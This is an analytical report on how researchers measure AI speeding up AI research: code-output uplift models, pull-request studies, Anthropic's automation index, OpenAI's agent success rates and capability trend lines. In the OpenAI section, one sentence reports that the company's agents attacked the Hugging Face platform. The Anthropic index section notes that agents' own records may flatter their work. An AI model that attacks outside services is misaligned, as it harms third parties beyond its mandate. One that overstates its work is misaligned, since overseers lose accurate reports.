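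Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the share of researchers' time spent on coding, β, stays the same. An eightfold rise in code then gives an uplift of 8^β, which is 2.83 if β is one-half, 2 if it is a third, and 1.7 if it is a quarter. His conclusion that the uplift is above 2 therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. He says he is very uncertain about this share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

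His second model lets the elasticity of substitution vary, so researchers can move time into or out of coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, they shift time to other work and spend only 17 percent of it coding. AI must make coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, they spend 83 percent of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of 4.8 is enough, and the uplift is 2.91.

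The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because the amount of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. Coding speed alone is much less informative, since the same speed-up can give very different uplifts depending on the elasticity. Kwa therefore prefers code output as a metric. The narrow range is also partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out when output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

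In Kwa's third model, AI can speed up low-stakes coding, such as writing a quick script, more than high-stakes coding, such as writing the software for a large experiment. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, AI would have to make low-stakes coding 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster for researchers to produce eight times as much code. The uplift would be 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the divisions of coding time that Kwa finds plausible.

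Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Any help with other work would add to that. In the simplest model, making everything else 1.3 times faster raises the uplift from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate because progress also depends on compute. With the weights he uses, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress only 1.77 times as fast.

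### Whether the extra code is worth as much

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is that Claude's code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and his third model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

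Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem much wordier. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise came entirely from wordier code, the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level would still imply an uplift of about 1.8 in his simplest model. He acknowledges, though, that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

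Much of the new code may also go into Cadillac tasks, extras that take little effort and add little value. Kwa replies that he already builds diminishing returns to extra code into his models. He also argues that code for these tasks can't be worthless if people choose sensibly. If a researcher still thinks a task is worth doing when AI makes it 25 times faster, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would take equally long by hand.

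But people don't always choose sensibly. Coding with agents may be more fun than reading results, and the developers in METR's trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa finds this plausible and thinks the distortion probably grows as AI gets better. The average also covers everyone who contributes code. If people who build products gained the most, research sped up less than the figure implies.

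Nate Rush, a coauthor of METR's trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he points out, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simplest model then gives these uplifts:

| Real increase in code | Coding took a third of the time | Coding took half | Coding took two-thirds |
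|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (Anthropic's count) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4-fold (wordier code) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold (Rush's example) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The estimate depends far more on how staff used to divide their time and on the value of the code than on the elasticity, which changed Kwa's estimate by only about 3 percent. Anthropic could use internal data to narrow down the first two. It has said that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though staff didn't all agree. Until Anthropic publishes more, the eightfold figure is decent evidence of a substantial uplift but weak evidence that the uplift is above 2.

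### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

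The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90 percent. If people had kept writing as many pull requests without AI as before, a 90 percent share would have meant ten times the output, but output only doubled.

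AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept growing as developers used AI more. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so more productive people may have used it more. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of a gain that grows with use.

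The company had made the number of pull requests a target, but developers weren't obviously gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. New features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance did. Working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. couldn't measure how much the added code was worth.

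The available measures of quality stayed fairly steady. The share of pull requests that colleagues merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. A sudden collapse in quality would show up in these figures, but code slowly becoming harder to maintain might not.

The gain was 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced developers on large, old projects. The company also had no limits on spending for AI tools, which made it an unusually good place for AI to help. Spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so tool costs per pull request rose more than tenfold.

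### From lines of code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives output after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently) as a multiple of output without them.

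| What they counted | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3x |

AI appears to have raised output by 180 percent when output is measured in commits, but by 30 percent when it is measured in releases. Wordier code may explain part of the steep drop after the first row, but it can't easily explain why releases rise so much less than pull requests. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They add together effects from different groups of adopters, so the multiples don't describe any one group. Independent agents can't publish a release themselves, so the figure for releases leaves out their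 effect.

Developers can also adopt a tool just as a busy period starts. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted either of two products without AI features. In the long run, commits didn't rise for one product and rose 23 percent for the other, compared with 109 percent for agents that work alongside the developer. A busy period could therefore account for only a small part of the rise in commits.

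The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't grown in any of the four. Many of the added apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

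These results suggest that Kwa's method can overstate uplift. His simplest formula would convert a 17.3-fold rise in lines of code into an uplift of 4.2, but these developers published only 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is rough, because many of the developers code only occasionally and each release may now contain more. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. If that figure applied to coding and other research work, Kwa's formula would require AI to have made coding about 270 times faster to explain Anthropic's eightfold rise. Either Anthropic's researchers can replace other work with code more easily than the estimate implies, or they write a lot of code that adds little to their research.

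### Human review and where to count

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

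*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds a similar decline in human review as signs of automation increase. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

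Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude check every proposed code change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, which makes it useful as an addition to human review but not as a replacement.

Less human review also changes what a count of merged code measures. A merged change used to mean that a colleague had probably read it and thought it worth having. If an AI reviewer approves most changes, or people approve them without reading them, more code can merge with no increase in useful work. Google's and Anthropic's figures both depend on approval, since Google counts code that engineers accept and Anthropic counts merged code.

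A laboratory could measure output later in the process by counting the improvements that hold up in a large test and go into the next model. These are its closest equivalent to a release. They are hard to inflate, unlike lines of code, but they are few and take months to confirm, and a laboratory can produce more of them by adding chips, without any help from AI. Counts of code exaggerate the size of a change, but they respond within weeks, so they can give an early sign of it.

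Counting at several stages would also show where work piles up. Suppose a team writes eight times as much code and runs three times as many experiments, but adopts no more improvements than before. Its researchers may be choosing weak ideas, or they may have a backlog of unchecked results. The team could tell these apart by recording how long finished experiments wait for review.

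## Company indices built from records of work

A laboratory's chat messages, internal documents and AI agent logs show what researchers asked agents to do, what the agents did and how often researchers had to correct them. There are too many of these records for people to read, so laboratories have AI models classify them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures based on such records in September 2026. Anthropic condensed its records into an index of how much of the research AI does. OpenAI published a set of separate series, including how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them.

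### How Anthropic builds its index

Anthropic describes its R&D Automation Index as a prototype. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

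This table applies five of the six levels from Epoch AI's task list to an invented example, a training run that keeps crashing.

| Level | The crashing run |
|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer finds the cause by hand |
| 2 | She asks a model to explain the error messages but does most of the work herself |
| 3 ("collaborates") | She tells an agent which settings to test and checks each result |
| 4 ("leads") | She asks an agent to fix the crash and reviews the fix |
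| 5 (fully autonomous) | The system notices the crash, finds the cause, tests a fix and installs it |

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude collaborates on about 90 percent, but that figure includes the 26 percent it leads.

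Claude didn't reach level 5 in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. At level 5, according to Mint, the AI identifies the problem, decides what work it requires and does that work. An agent that finishes a six-hour task without help is still at level 4 if a researcher chose the task and supervised the agent.

Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly but seems to have released only this first set of figures. In early November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of the company's progress, according to ETV Bharat.

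### What the 26 percent is a share of

Anthropic has to decide how much each category counts when it combines ratings of hundreds of categories into one percentage. IT之家 doesn't explain the weighting in its account. Counting every category equally ignores how much work each one involves. A better weight is the hours a person would need without AI, although someone has to estimate them. Weighting by current staff hours would hide most of the work Claude takes over. If Claude takes over a quarter of the work and supervision takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, that quarter shrinks to about 3 percent of staff hours.

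The result also depends on which month the tasks come from. Anthropic drew its tasks from July 2026, when AI had already changed what people worked on. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, but nobody would have bothered with 16 of those in February. Claude then leads only 10 of the 84 tasks that existed in both months, or 12 percent. Price indices have the same problem when people change what they buy, and statistical agencies sometimes calculate the index with both the old and the new shopping basket. Anthropic could similarly calculate its index with both February's and July's tasks.

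An index that counts only the work above a cutoff can also jump when the underlying change is moderate. Suppose the true level of AI involvement in February was spread evenly across categories from 2.5 to 4, so that Claude led almost none of the work. If every category rose by 0.4 of a level by August, the range would be 2.9 to 4.4, and Claude would lead 27 percent of the work and at least collaborate on 93 percent. These invented numbers are close to the published ones, so the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is compatible with a gain of less than half a level everywhere. Publishing the share at every level for every month would better show the speed of the change and make it safer to extrapolate the index, which some forecasters already do.

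### Errors by the AI rater

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, Business Today reports. Even a fairly accurate rater can produce a misleading index.

Suppose Claude leads 10 of every 100 tasks. The rater misses 20 percent of those, so it counts 8. It also wrongly counts 10 percent of the other 90 tasks, which adds 9. The index is then 17 percent when the true share is 10 percent, and more than half of the tasks it counts are errors. The rater wrongly counts more tasks than it misses because there are nine times as many tasks it could wrongly count.

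If the error rates are known, the true share is

(reading − w) / (1 − m − w),

where m is the fraction of real cases that the rater misses and w is the fraction of other tasks that it wrongly counts. For a reading of 26 percent, the formula gives:

| Real cases missed | Others wrongly counted | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |

The last row has the same true share as the example with an index of 17 percent. If a more generous rater replaced the first one, the index would rise from 17 to 26 percent with no change in how anyone worked.

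Anthropic's rater can have wrongly counted very few of the February tasks as led by Claude, because the reading for that month was below 1 percent. A rater that made this mistake on 10 percent of the tasks Claude didn't lead would have produced a reading of about 10 percent even if Claude led nothing. The error rate may be higher for August, when more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so many more tasks were probably near the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". If an engineer gives an agent a general request and then redirects it twice, careful raters could disagree about the level. Some of the records are presumably also the agents' own accounts of their work, which may be too flattering.

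Human reviewers could measure the AI rater's error by rating a sample of tasks themselves. In the first example, they might check 200 tasks that the AI rater counted as led and 200 that it didn't. They would confirm about 94 of the first group and find about 5 missed cases in the second. They would then estimate the true share at 0.17 × 94/200 + 0.83 × 5/200, or about 10 percent, with a margin of error of 2 points. Four hundred ratings are not many for a company that has already extracted 15,000 tasks. The reviewers would need access to the records, and ideally to the people who did the work, because the records may not show how much thought those people put into a task.

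### OpenAI's internal series

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on September 6, 2026. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

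| Series | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at API list prices | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| The same for the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in units of eight hours | 3.1 per human workday (August) | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March) | 46% |
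| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that agents finish alone | 13% (March) | 35% |

The first three rows measure how much researchers use AI. Spending can rise because staff give agents more work, agents use more computing on the same work, or staff switch to a more expensive model.

The earlier report gave running time per human workday, and the later one gave it per calendar day. An average of 5.7 per calendar day is about 40 a week, or about 8 per workday if people work five days a week. Measured per workday, running time therefore rose from 3.1 to about 8, a much bigger increase than the published change from 3.1 to 5.7.

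OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown significantly. From July 20, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted the environments it uses for training. If the restrictions stopped some people from running experiments, those people would drop out of the average. For example, if 100 people ran 1,000 experiments one month and 60 people ran 720 the next, the average would rise from 10 to 12 while the total fell by 28 percent.

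A data series on compute shows how much such restrictions slow work. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent, but work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Counting only Astra's training runs would have greatly exaggerated the slowdown.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents generated into types of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January most of the text was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. This small share is only weak evidence that AI has little influence on plans, because a short suggestion can affect a project more than thousands of lines of code do.

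For its November report, OpenAI therefore asked researchers where their main ideas had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes the answers. Staff working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

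OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less help. One of their main technical support channels gets fewer new posts per day, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. This evidence is modest, but collecting it didn't require anyone to judge an agent's work.

OpenAI's surveys allow a rough estimate of uplift. Staff said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. A team of ten would then be about as well off with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the twelvefold gain reported at Anthropic, though respondents had to weigh AI against colleagues, so the survey is closer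 to METR's questions about value. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. If they are right, OpenAI's models have probably passed the "High" threshold in its safety framework, which refers to an assistant about as good as such an engineer.

### How often agents finish a task

For its September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line hint or an hour of debugging, so this share doesn't show how much of the researcher's time the agent saved.

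The November figures are for tasks that agents finished on their own. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take her six hours. She spends 15 minutes on each request and 30 minutes checking each result, then does the failed tasks herself. At March's success rate of 13 percent, she spends 59.7 hours in total instead of 60, so the agent is barely worth using. At October's 35 percent, she spends 46.5 hours, a task speed-up of 1.3. The gain would be larger if she could get the agent to complete some failed tasks by giving it a hint, and smaller if she overlooked mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction.

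Success also varies widely by type of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, 72 percent of technical questions, 29 percent of tasks building environments for training and testing models, and 25 percent of tasks involving code that runs finished models. If a laboratory's tasks were split evenly between monitoring and code that runs finished models, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to 65.5 percent without any improvement in the agents.

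OpenAI warned that a change in which tasks researchers delegate might explain part of the increase in its success rate. Its data make this plausible, because use of agents grew especially fast for monitoring and technical help, which had the two highest success rates. But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating what the October rate would have been with March's mix of tasks.

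Anthropic has published a similar measure with much higher success rates. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic defines difficulty by how open-ended a problem is and OpenAI by how long it would take a person, and the companies use different judges, so the higher rates probably don't mean that Anthropic's tasks are twice as easy. Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in its rates.

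### The 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, draws a much more skeptical conclusion from OpenAI's September data. He looked at the 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time without help. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, agents succeeded only 86 percent of the time, and he put the horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July as a whole. July alone looked similar, so he saw little sign of growth.

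OpenAI's claim that success rates generally rose can still be true. The 80% horizon depends on the short tasks that agents already do fairly well, so it can stay the same while success on long tasks improves. In March, agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. By October they finished 46%, which puts the 50% horizon at around two hours. It must have been considerably shorter in March.

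Some failures on short tasks may also have nothing to do with the agent's ability. If one request in ten is bound to fail because it is ambiguous or a tool is broken, the agent has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam allowed for such failures in a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used OpenAI's newer data, and still estimated only 16 minutes. He got about 9 minutes from a similar chart that Google published for a single period. The difference between his two OpenAI figures doesn't measure growth, because OpenAI had updated its method and Naam had added his adjustment.

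The result looks very low next to METR's estimate of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on its test tasks. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster. Three hours for the programmer could be 18 minutes for the expert, which is close to Naam's figure. He argues that the gap is now too large for this explanation, because extrapolations from benchmark scores for newer models are 33 times OpenAI's real horizon. But errors in those extrapolations could account for some of the gap.

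Naam's reading is good evidence that agents aren't yet reliable enough to complete a long research project alone. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step project would complete all ten only 11 percent of the time, unless it could notice and repair its own mistakes. The reading is weaker evidence that agents can't speed up research when people are involved, because a researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that fails half the time, as long as checking is quick.

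### What a recurring indicator needs

An index is most useful when a company publishes it repeatedly and readers can tell a change in the work from a change in the measurement. The company has to keep its definitions fixed or, when it changes them, calculate the index under both the old and new definitions for a while. People should audit a random sample at every release, since error rates can change along with the work. When the company adopts a new rater, it should use it on old records too and publish any revised figures next to the original ones. It should also state what the percentage is a share of, including the weights and anything it left out.

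| Requirement | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | So far: it uses Epoch AI's published levels | Partly: the method changed in November |
| Human audit of a sample | None reported | None reported |
| Old periods re-rated with a new rater | Too early to tell after one release | Probably: the November series goes back to March |
| Published revisions | Too early to tell | Partly: there is a new series, but the change of method makes comparison with September difficult |
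| Stated denominator | Partly: it gives the numbers of tasks and categories, but apparently not the weights | Mostly: it states the task lengths and the main exclusions |

The most serious weakness is the lack of audits, since neither company seems to have published an error rate for its AI rater. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of agents' success are complex to develop and validate. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would also verify its safety practices. They could rate the sample themselves, which would be more convincing than an audit by Anthropic's own staff.

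Comparing companies is also difficult when the number of people using the agents is missing. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 eight-hour units of agent time a day. Comparing this with OpenAI's 5.7 per researcher would require dividing it by the number of people the agents worked for.

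Anthropic's next release will test the index, particularly if a newer Claude model does the rating. Suppose the new model rates Claude's share of the work at 40 percent for the latest month and 30 percent for August. Claude's share would then have risen by 10 points, but comparing the new 40 percent with the published August figure of 26 percent would suggest a rise of 14.

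## Trend lines in model capability and efficiency

Another way to look for acceleration is to measure what a laboratory's research produces, rather than how the work is done. If AI makes research faster, new models should arrive sooner or improve more on old ones, and a plot of their scores against time should get steeper. Outsiders can draw this plot from public benchmark results, without the laboratory's internal records.

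### How the ECI combines different tests

A single test rarely stays useful for long, because old tests saturate and new ones are too hard for older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by using the results of models that have taken several tests to link the easy tests to the hard ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

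1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 0.2 per point, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is 5 points above the difficulty, 88 percent at 10 points above, and 98 percent at 20 points above. Beyond that, scores are so close to 100 percent that they hardly distinguish one model from another.

Two models with no test in common can be compared through a third model that has taken both tests. Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy test, model C scores 50 percent on a hard one, and model B scores 73 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, B is 5 capability points above A and 5 below C, so C is 10 points above A. Ho and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores. They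 didn't use release dates in the fit, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time.

The size of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, and in their fit, a gain of 4 to 5 ECI points corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete.

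A single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A claim that the rate of progress has doubled also assumes that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If a point near 160 represented only half as much improvement as a point near 130, a line that became twice as steep would show no acceleration. The straight historical trend and the link to time horizons are mildly reassuring, but neither proves that the points are equal.

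### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration by creating artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast. With a moderate amount of noise in the scores, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average. Surprisingly, the method detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner than twofold ones.

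The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, ranging from 14 to 54 percent. If an acceleration had a 20 percent chance of being under way and the method never missed a real one, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

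When they applied the method to real models, it detected a break in April 2024. On the ECI's scale, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before the break and 16 points a year after it. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 1.95, just below the twofold rise they had set as the threshold for an alarm.

### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest test fits one straight line before a break date and another after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If a company's models gained 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 after it, the ratio is 1.9. METR reported the same ratio for Anthropic's index in November 2026.

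Such a ratio takes time to establish. Two months after the break, the faster line is only 2.25 points above where the old line would have been, so an error of two points in one model's score could make an acceleration appear or hide a real one. After a year, the gap is 13.5 points.

The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the break and how long the earlier period is. If progress ran at 15 points a year until six months ago and at 28.5 since, a break placed a year ago would mix six slow months with six fast ones, giving a later slope of about 21.75 and a ratio of 1.45. If the earlier period is instead the one before April 2024, when progress ran at 8 points a year, a later rate of 28.5 gives a ratio of about 3.4.

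Progress may also have changed gradually, or jumped once and then continued at a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves. In the formulas, t is time and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own rate, with a possible jump between them |
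| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines | It changes at most once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at date t₀ |

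A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier models and tested how well the curve predicted scores over the following six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the test.

Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted four series: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one series, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth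 rate. This matters for forecasting because a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can fit the past two years similarly well but give very different forecasts for the next two.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models in this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

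Analysts must also choose which models to include. They usually keep only those that set a new record, but this can make a company that releases models more often seem to progress faster. Epoch AI tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in the days between releases, and its broad conclusions held in all of them. Unreleased models are harder to handle because outsiders can't plot them.

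### What made progress faster in 2024

The curves don't show why progress sped up. The same few months brought reasoning models, reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. The three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A new training method would explain this pattern better than a general speed-up of research by AI tools.

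The April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found fits less well with reasoning models as the cause, because it came several months before those models spread. The method may explain the early date. If the two fitted lines have to meet at the break, they can't represent a sudden jump, so the best fit starts the steeper line early.

Faster growth in training compute can also steepen a trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 13 ECI points a year over the period they studied. Roughly 7 points came from better algorithms and data, and 6 from training compute, which grew about 4.5-fold a year. If compute had grown 20-fold a year, the models would have gained about 19 points a year, almost 50% more, without any change in how well researchers worked.

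### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The argument over attribution became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted the trend three times, placing the break at a different one of the three preceding models each time. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the break was placed.

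The highest ratio comes from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. An error of 3 points in the Mythos score would change the slope over those two months by 18 points a year. Such an error was quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, and Anthropic warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could shift the result.

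Todd reads Anthropic's index as showing six months of progress in two months. He also reports that outside observers who converted the scores to the public ECI found Mythos Preview close to the trend. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both results rest on the same Anthropic data. The conversion compares Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so the model could have been a jump for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the industry.

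Todd thinks the two most plausible explanations are catching up and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that five times as much training compute adds about 6 ECI points, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. The close match is partly luck, since price is a poor guide to training compute and the estimates come from much older models. Still, it shows that a jump this large needn't involve any help from AI.

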